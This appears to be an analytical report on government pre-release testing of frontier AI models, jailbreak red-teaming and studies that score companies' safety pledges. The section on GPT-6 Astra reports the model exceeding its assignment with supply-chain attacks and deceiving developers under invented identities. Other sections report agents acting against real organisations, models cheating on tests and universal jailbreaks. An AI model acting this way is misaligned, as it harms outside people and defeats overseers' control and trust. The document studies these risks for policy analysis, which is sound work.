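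Testing the classifier was difficult because the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So they used more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and the agency checked whether each result matched the correct label. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

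In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. For these figures to be consistent, nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been dangerous, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if the total was close to 300. That is too few to rule out false alarms, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80.

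Even a low rate of false alarms matters because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones in real use. If 100,000 people asked about nuclear subjects and ten of them wanted help with a weapon, a 1% error rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught dangerous test questions from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Neither result shows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

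The government's contribution is clearer here than in the other cases, because Anthropic could hardly have written the warning signs without the agency's classified knowledge. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency if they chose. It introduced its own classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards and made no public commitment to keep it.

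### UK AISI's safeguard work in 2026

UK AISI automated more of its attacks in 2026. In February it published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that, according to the institute's index of its work, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation should make retesting easier, since testers can run the same search again after each repair. Developers have also automated their attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

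By May, UK AISI's red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI first activated its safeguards for models with high hacking ability that February. It therefore had less experience with them than with its biological safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. He did not give a time for breaking the repaired system.

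UK AISI also extended its work to other companies and other kinds of safeguards. On May 5 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers use internally.

In October UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that filtering dangerous material out of their training data worked as a safeguard, but that further training could still undo it. Reporting and patching flaws works poorly for such models, because a developer can't fix copies that other people are already running. A safeguard built in during training may be the only one that stays with the model after it is downloaded, so it matters more that the safeguard is hard to undo.

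The tests themselves can put outsiders at risk. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On October 1 it described changes to the security of its evaluations and said what work remained.

Access also depends on the developer's continued consent. In September Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. Testers can still find weaknesses after a release, but by then it is too late for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the model.

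### How long a safeguard lasts against experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a safeguard's strength by timing how long its experts need to find a strong universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. Experts broke the first with a jailbreak that was already public, but for the second they had to develop a new one, which took about 40 times as long.

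Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, set that result beside two other comparisons.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

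A model can have strong protection against biological misuse and very little against other dangers. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The times don't predict how long a criminal would need. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, while a well-funded group might have methods the institute hasn't tried. Davies called the measure "pretty rough". The ten-minute figure excludes the time someone else spent discovering the public jailbreak, so it exaggerates the improvement. But the testers have also become more skilled, which makes newer safeguards look weaker than they would have against the same testers a year earlier.

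A safeguard that experts can break may still delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies can produce this year may be widely available later. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can give governments and other defenders time to prepare before criminals gain access to such abilities.

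### Why cooperation can't take all the credit

UK AISI attributes the differences in safeguard strength mainly to the effort and money that companies put into their defences. It found little evidence that more capable models are better protected without such investment. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

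The companies also did a great deal of safeguards work outside joint testing with governments. Anthropic's safeguards plan included classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also pays members of the public to find weaknesses. OpenAI put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns and worked with several other outside partners. Even without government testers, the companies might have learned of some of the same flaws, though perhaps later.

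The 40-fold difference between the two models is also weak evidence of progress at any one company. UK AISI didn't name the models or say whether the same developer made both. Its experts needed about ten times as long to break some recent models as others, so part of the 40-fold gap could reflect a lasting difference between developers rather than improvement over time.

The effect of joint work would be hard to isolate even within one company. Suppose experts need one hour to break a safeguard in January and seven in July. If the developer's new classifier alone would have raised the time to five hours, government findings added at most two of the six extra hours. To measure the effect, a developer could keep two copies of the safeguard, one with only its own improvements and one that also includes the repairs prompted by government reports. A team that hadn't seen the reports could then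 attack both. The published accounts don't include such a comparison.

### Unpublished failures and the cost of repairs

Outsiders see only a selection of the findings. When UK AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Five months later it was still keeping much of its research private. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is unfixed, because publication would help attackers. But it can also hide reports that a company rejected and repairs that failed. If testers reported 40 weaknesses and a company fixed 15, an account of those 15 could look the same as one from a company that had fixed everything.

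The repairs that became public mostly served the companies' own interests. OpenAI had no reason to leave the flaws in ChatGPT Agent unfixed once it knew they exposed customers' accounts to strangers. It also kept UK AISI's biosecurity work separate from any one launch and released two major products while that work was under way. This arrangement lets testing continue after a release, but it also means OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the testers to finish before launching a product.

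Redesigning its safeguards probably took Anthropic more work than patching the one jailbreak would have. The company presents the redesign as its own choice, and a developer that wants reliable protection might make that choice as soon as it understood the weakness.

A developer and a government would be more likely to disagree over how strict a classifier should be. A stricter one blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones from paying customers. If a developer wanted a looser setting but adopted a stricter one because government testers insisted, cooperation would have constrained it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described such a disagreement in its 2025 account.

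## Government tests before release and what developers did with the results

British and American officials have tested leading models before release since 2024, but the published accounts of their best-known tests don't show that any finding delayed or stopped a launch. In the closest case, Google reportedly planned in autumn 2026 to hold back the wide release of its Gemini 4 Argon model until US agencies had finished testing it.

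A finding can change a release only if it reaches the developer in time, is serious enough to act on, and adds something to what the developer already knows.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes published the results of two joint tests in late 2024. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says only that the testers had access for "a limited period". The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it.

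The model's hacking ability was close to that of models already available. It solved 13 of the 40 public challenges set by the American testers, one fewer than the best comparison model. UK AISI used 47 challenges, and the model solved 36% of those at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29% for the best comparison model. On biology research questions, it usually scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when the American testers gave it specialist software. UK AISI kept its biology findings private.

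The American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI also tried its own jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results in its commentary *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*.

Anthropic had these results when it released the model, and NIST mentions no change that the company made in response. But the institutes also wrote that other AI systems had the same weakness, so Anthropic probably learned little from the results. A jailbroken model also adds less danger if it is about as capable as models that people can already jailbreak. Weak safeguards alone didn't stop this launch, but the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done about a more alarming result.

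The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. OpenAI also received the findings before the release, and the institutes published them 13 days afterward. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from four other American agencies helped, including the NSA on hacking and the National Institutes of Health on biology. This time the institutes published no safeguard tests.

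On the US institute's hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 out of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14, but on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. Overall, the testers judged o1 roughly level with existing models, apart from some extra skill in cryptography, so the results gave OpenAI no obvious reason to delay the release.

The early version of o1 that testers received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds, but warned that a version that used tools better might score higher on many tests. If a developer fixes such faults between the test and the launch, the government's estimate of the model's abilities will be too low.

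### Claude Mythos Preview

By spring 2026, UK AISI was testing whether models could carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on individual hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, according to the institute's index of its work. Soon afterwards it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations.

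Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported more detailed results in May. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Mythos succeeded in about six of ten attempts, up from three of ten in April. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about three of ten attempts. The site said it couldn't confirm these figures because it couldn't open UK AISI's own page.

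Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete an attack but too few to measure how reliably it does so. If Mythos's true success rate had been a little under half in both months, chance alone would have produced a difference of three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved partners in April. The May results came too late to explain that decision. The April test is also a doubtful explanation, because Anthropic had good evidence of the danger without a government test. It was itself promoting the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Mozilla, which had early access, used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

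### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The safety report it published that day, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes findings from UK AISI, so OpenAI had them before the launch. UK AISI published its own report on September 28.

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which other language models simulated the results of all its actions, so it could not reach any real system. Astra sometimes went beyond its assignment and launched supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target depends on. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and deceived their developers with invented identities, first making genuine contributions to win their trust.

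Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. UK AISI also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research without being asked to, and found none.

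The attacks are hard to interpret because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions. UK AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI launched Astra.

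OpenAI itself decided to launch Astra. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. At launch, OpenAI introduced a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. The system addresses the kind of behaviour that UK AISI found, but OpenAI attributes it to the company's own experience of using Astra internally, so it is weak evidence of government influence.

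The security company Socket complained in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the British findings. The announcement instead cited a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time. The two results come from different tests and can both be true, but customers who read only the announcement would have seen only the favourable one.

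### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would gather testers' feedback before a wider release, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent outside testing for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation.

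Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google would release the model widely only after it had finished testing with US agencies and trusted partners. If so, each week that Google waited for the tests to finish cost it sales. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have accepted such a condition in the earlier cases.

Even this case does not show that the government constrained Google. The company said it limited the release because of the risk of misuse by hackers, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos in a similar way. Google might have spent the same weeks collecting feedback from private testers.

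The table sets out the main cases. The developer made the release decision in each of them.

| Model | Government testers' access | Main finding | When the developer had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (October 2024) | "Limited period" before release | Similar to existing models; jailbreaks usually worked | Before release | Anthropic released it |
| o1 (December 2024) | "Limited period"; version had trouble with tools | Mostly level with existing models | Before release | OpenAI released it |
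| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Start and length undisclosed | Much better at long simulated attacks | Unclear | Anthropic limited it to approved partners |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | None for UK AISI before release | No UK AISI result | Not applicable | Anthropic released it to selected US organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Included the model's raw reasoning | Unsanctioned attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs | Before release | OpenAI released it |
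| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Early access for the US government | US testing still under way at the announcement | Not applicable at the announcement | Google kept it from the public at first |

### What CAISI's 40 evaluations show

CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month over the 20 months since the first agreements. That suggests a much larger programme than these cases do. CAISI could hardly have done that many if developers had regularly refused access, so the number is decent evidence that cooperation was routine.

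The figure is much less informative about releases. NIST counts evaluations made under its agreements with developers, which cover models before and after release, and doesn't give separate totals for the two. CAISI could have reached 40 evaluations by testing 40 unreleased models once each, or by testing eight models for five dangers each. The notice doesn't name the models or report how many findings were serious, how many reached the developer before launch, or how many led to a change.

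NIST added that some of the models "remain unreleased". Bad test results may have kept them off the market, but the developers may also have planned to release them later or built them only for research. CAISI would have to disclose what it found and what the developers had planned to show that the tests delayed any release.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two years of testing to show how models' abilities changed, but it also doesn't show how individual findings affected companies' launch decisions.

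### How long testers have and what they can see

Outside testers usually work in the short period between a model's completion and its launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found that the longest continuous access one developer had given any outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. That developer's testers included CAISI and UK AISI.

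Some testers get much less access. Apollo Research, a private group that studies deception by AI models, had three days with Astra, and could run large numbers of tests while reading the model's reasoning on only two of those days. In about half of the samples at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

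A short test tends to underestimate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that models could complete harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, which takes time and money. It also found models cheating in every test of hacking ability it ran. A high score may therefore reflect a shortcut, so testers need time to read through what the model did. In late 2024 both institutes had already warned that more time and resources could change their conclusions.

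The depth of access also varies, and in the publicly described cases testers could see considerably more in 2026 than in 2024. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a forum post called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compared UK AISI's access unfavourably with Google DeepMind's arrangements, which had let outside groups turn the company's safety filters down or off. By 2026 UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning. It had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with live internet access and the hacking classifiers disabled, according to OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations.

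### Missing and late access

Developers have sometimes given no access. In April 2024, Politico reported that leading companies had not given UK AISI the pre-release access that the British government said they had promised. Two months earlier, UK AISI had announced that pre-release testing was under way. Both accounts could be true, since UK AISI would have needed access to only one company's model to begin testing.

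The following year, it was unclear whether UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to a timeline compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, the model was available by early April 2025, but Google had not published a safety report because it considered the release "experimental". On April 9, Google declined to answer direct questions from Fortune about UK AISI's role. The first safety report came out a week later and did not mention outside testing. A revised version on April 28 mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

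PauseAI has an interest in presenting Google's conduct as a broken promise, and Google's silence doesn't prove that UK AISI had no access. But the sequence shows that a commitment is weaker if "experimental" models don't count as releases, because a developer can then give the public access to a model before it has to report on the tests.

The clearest refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern among British officials, according to eWeek, citing the Financial Times. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected American organisations, but this doesn't fully explain the refusal, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let UK AISI test it. Another possible reason is an American request to test models before UK AISI does. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues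 to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

These cases are hard to classify as breaches because none of the published British memorandums requires a company to supply a particular model by a particular date. Anthropic therefore broke no published term when UK AISI lost its chance to test Mythos 5.1 before launch.

### Who decides on a release

Critics of voluntary testing object that government testers have no power to stop a release, so a developer can read a warning and launch anyway. Astra is the best evidence for this objection, because OpenAI knew that UK AISI had seen the model attack targets outside its assignment, and OpenAI's own leaders decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports the objection less well because its weaknesses were common at the time, and o1 is barely relevant. Mythos 5.1 shows another weakness of voluntary testing,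 that a developer can avoid an unwelcome finding by withholding the model.

Defenders reply that testers don't need a veto, because companies take their advice and publicity puts pressure on those that don't. The repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made to their safeguards in 2025 support the claim about advice, although OpenAI kept its biological safeguards work separate from its launch dates. The public record probably understates how often advice matters, because advice is private and a developer that postponed a launch after a CAISI warning would have little reason to announce it.

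The institutes usually publish their findings after a model's release, when publicity can influence only how people use the model and what the company does next. They published 28 days after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 days after o1 and 25 days after Astra. OpenAI's system card did make some of the Astra findings public on launch day, but OpenAI controlled how they were presented and what was emphasized.

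The UK AI Security Institute's stated purpose fits this longer timescale. In its August 2026 report on the hacking test whose agents had targeted real people and organisations, the institute wrote that it exists to uncover such behaviour so that people can address it "before more capable models are widely deployed". Investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

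Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. It later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. This is the best support for the reply that publicising findings can influence developers, but it is unclear how much the publicity contributed. Anthropic was already reviewing its security testing after other incidents, and it measured the improvement with its own test, which it said does not predict real-world behaviour.

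Officials with the power to block releases would also have to decide how much evidence they need. On September 3, UK AISI did not yet know whether Astra attacked its targets only because it had identified them as fake. Officials would have had to either hold back the model while the experiments continued or approve it and learn the answer after customers had started using it.

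## Studies that score companies against their promises

Accounts of individual tests cover only a few models, most of them from two or three companies. Researchers have also turned the pledges into checklists and scored the signatories against them. These scores allow comparisons across many companies, but they depend heavily on what each company chose to publish.

### The White House commitments as a checklist

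In August 2025 Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats and limits access to staff who need it.

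A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company could raise its score by publishing more. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Slightly more than half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing yes at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the scoring therefore depended on judgement, and Wang and colleagues blame the vague wording of the commitments for many of the disagreements.

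The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off. Every indicator counts equally, so a company's score is its points divided by 30. OpenAI's score breaks down as follows.

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 |
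| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 |
| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 4 |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 5 |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 3 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

OpenAI scored 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. The commitments have different numbers of indicators, so public reporting counts for nearly a quarter of the score, while rewards for reporting flaws count for only a fifteenth. Weighting each commitment equally would have raised OpenAI's score to 85% but cut that of Stability AI, which makes image models, from 37% to 30%.

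Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this promise, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text and 100% in the tables. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

The best result, 92% for identifying AI-generated sound and images, is partly due to the scoring method. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce sound or images, and the researchers automatically gave them all four points. Apple earned only four points on the whole checklist, so a company that made only text models could have matched its score without doing anything.

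Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, because of their 2024 memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute. The memorandums came a year after the White House pledge, so the pledge may have contributed to them. But 14 other companies made the same pledge and earned no point, which suggests that the pledge wasn't enough on its own.

### Why the leading companies score higher

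The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, since it has published technical reports partly for that purpose. Early signatories also had slightly longer to produce evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect instead that the commitments already suited the early signatories' businesses. The July text named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as examples of the frontier, while some of the other signatories hardly develop models. Large developers can also afford more staff to write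 the documents that earn points.

The two patterns are hard to separate because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company's score is only slight evidence against the idea that signing early made the difference.

Part of the Forum members' lead also comes from the scoring method. Companies earned a point for belonging to a group that shares information about risks, and most of them earned it through the Forum. This accounts for about 3 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so scoring them before and after that date would be a better test of its influence, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

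### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The promise made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, found frameworks from 12 companies. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but appear on neither list, so 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, with two cases unclear.

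In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) also put the total at 12 in May 2025, so it doesn't seem to have grown in the three months after the deadline. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute still listed no framework for Zhipu (now Z.ai) in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

All 12 companies with a framework had signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed them nor published a framework. One would expect this pattern if the commitments made a difference, but Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the summit, so the commitments can't have prompted those.

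Being based in China may explain the Chinese companies' behaviour better than whether they signed the pledge. The three Chinese signatories on the lists, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, published no framework either. China already requires security assessments before public-facing models are released. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A Chinese company without a Seoul-style framework may therefore have made other safety promises, and may test its models more than the lack of a framework suggests.

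### How much the frameworks promise

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little, so Stelling and colleagues graded the contents of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They marked each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. They weighted the criteria by importance within four areas and counted the areas equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an average of 34%.

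That was the highest score, followed by OpenAI's 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, some gaps are basic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on having a process to discover unforeseen kinds of danger. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role.

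Stelling and colleagues estimated how much better a framework could be by combining the highest mark that any company had earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted every best practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. As a simplified example, suppose one company scores 75% on governance and 25% on risk analysis, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 50%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 75%.

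Many of the parts missing from one company's framework already appear in another's, which weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a stronger one. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the companies' best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail the role of a senior officer responsible for risk, although naming one doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

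However, 54% probably overstates what any one company could easily promise. If the graders were slightly too generous to one framework on a criterion, picking the highest mark would carry that error into the total. A promise can also be much easier for one company to make than for another. For example, a developer whose models are years behind the frontier can promise to stop at a dangerous threshold without expecting to reach it soon.

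The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped one of the companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI's help may have raised that score by making the framework better, but also by fitting it to the ideas of the people who later graded it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence for its index. The newest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to June 3. Besides company documents, the institute collected safety test results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire. A panel of seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

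Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business each received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The table compares these grades with the other two sets of scores for companies that appear in at least two of the three sets.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
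|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave full credit for evidence of a step that met a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues reserved full marks for an exemplary written policy. All three studies rank the companies in broadly similar order, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top. This agreement is limited confirmation, because all three teams relied heavily on documents the companies wrote.

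Rankings can also change with the choice of evidence. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in the study of frameworks, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written promises. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on some subjects, while AI Lab Watch also gave credit for safety research and reports on models.

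Seven companies appear in both the 2026 index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Six of them improved their scores, by 0.02 to 0.26 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. But the 2026 reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The scores average many practices, so a company can improve its grade by publishing longer reports even if it abandons the promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice.

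xAI was the exception, falling from 1.23 to 0.65. It also failed to return the questionnaire for the first time, so part of the fall may reflect less disclosure rather than worse conduct. Answering the questionnaire is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer that tests its models carefully but opposes such a ban can therefore lose credit for its political position.

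### What a score can show

Studies that score companies against a checklist work best when the company promised to publish something, as the Seoul signatories did. They can also reveal when a company has removed a promise from its policy or made the wording vaguer.

A low score is much weaker evidence of a broken promise when the company promised to do something but not to disclose it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reports, required publication. A company could have protected its model weights well and still scored zero because it didn't disclose how. Wang and colleagues recognise that publishing every detail of a company's security could help thieves. But every security practice they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, so they think others could reveal more without much risk.

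Microsoft, for example, scored zero on having a programme to detect insider threats. A company of its size very likely has one, so the zero is better evidence about its disclosures than about its security. For the same reason, the 53% average doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises.

Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues chose to credit a company for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against that step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers wrote that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

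The study of frameworks has a similar weakness, because Stelling and colleagues took each company's promises at face value. A company that promises to pause at a stated threshold and then ignores it will score higher than one that says only that it "may consider" pausing and does pause. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report its framework had led readers to expect. They also warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

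Even an accurate score can't show that a promise caused a practice. Every company earned the point for the White House commitment to report what its models can do, but companies advertise that anyway. A better test would compare scores before and after the pledge and include companies that never signed. If signatories rose from 15 points to 21 while similar non-signatories rose from 15 to 19, the pledge might explain two of the signatories' six extra points. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and no non-signatories. They recommend that companies making future commitments report what they did differently as a result.

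### Compliance reviews by outsiders

Homewood and colleagues propose having an independent reviewer check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer could read internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems, then publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential information behind it. A company could then get credit for strong security measures that it keeps confidential. It would also be harder for a company to hide that it had ignored its published policy.

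They expect such reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. Research on auditing suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell an auditor about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Reviews could also benefit competitors, because some frameworks let a company accept more risk if its rivals have already released similar systems. Reliable evidence that rivals are being careful could reduce the pressure to rush.

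Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition, which differ greatly in how much they would reveal.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a group that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| What do they examine? | How the company is organised and what it has published | Also its procedures, with staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
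| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
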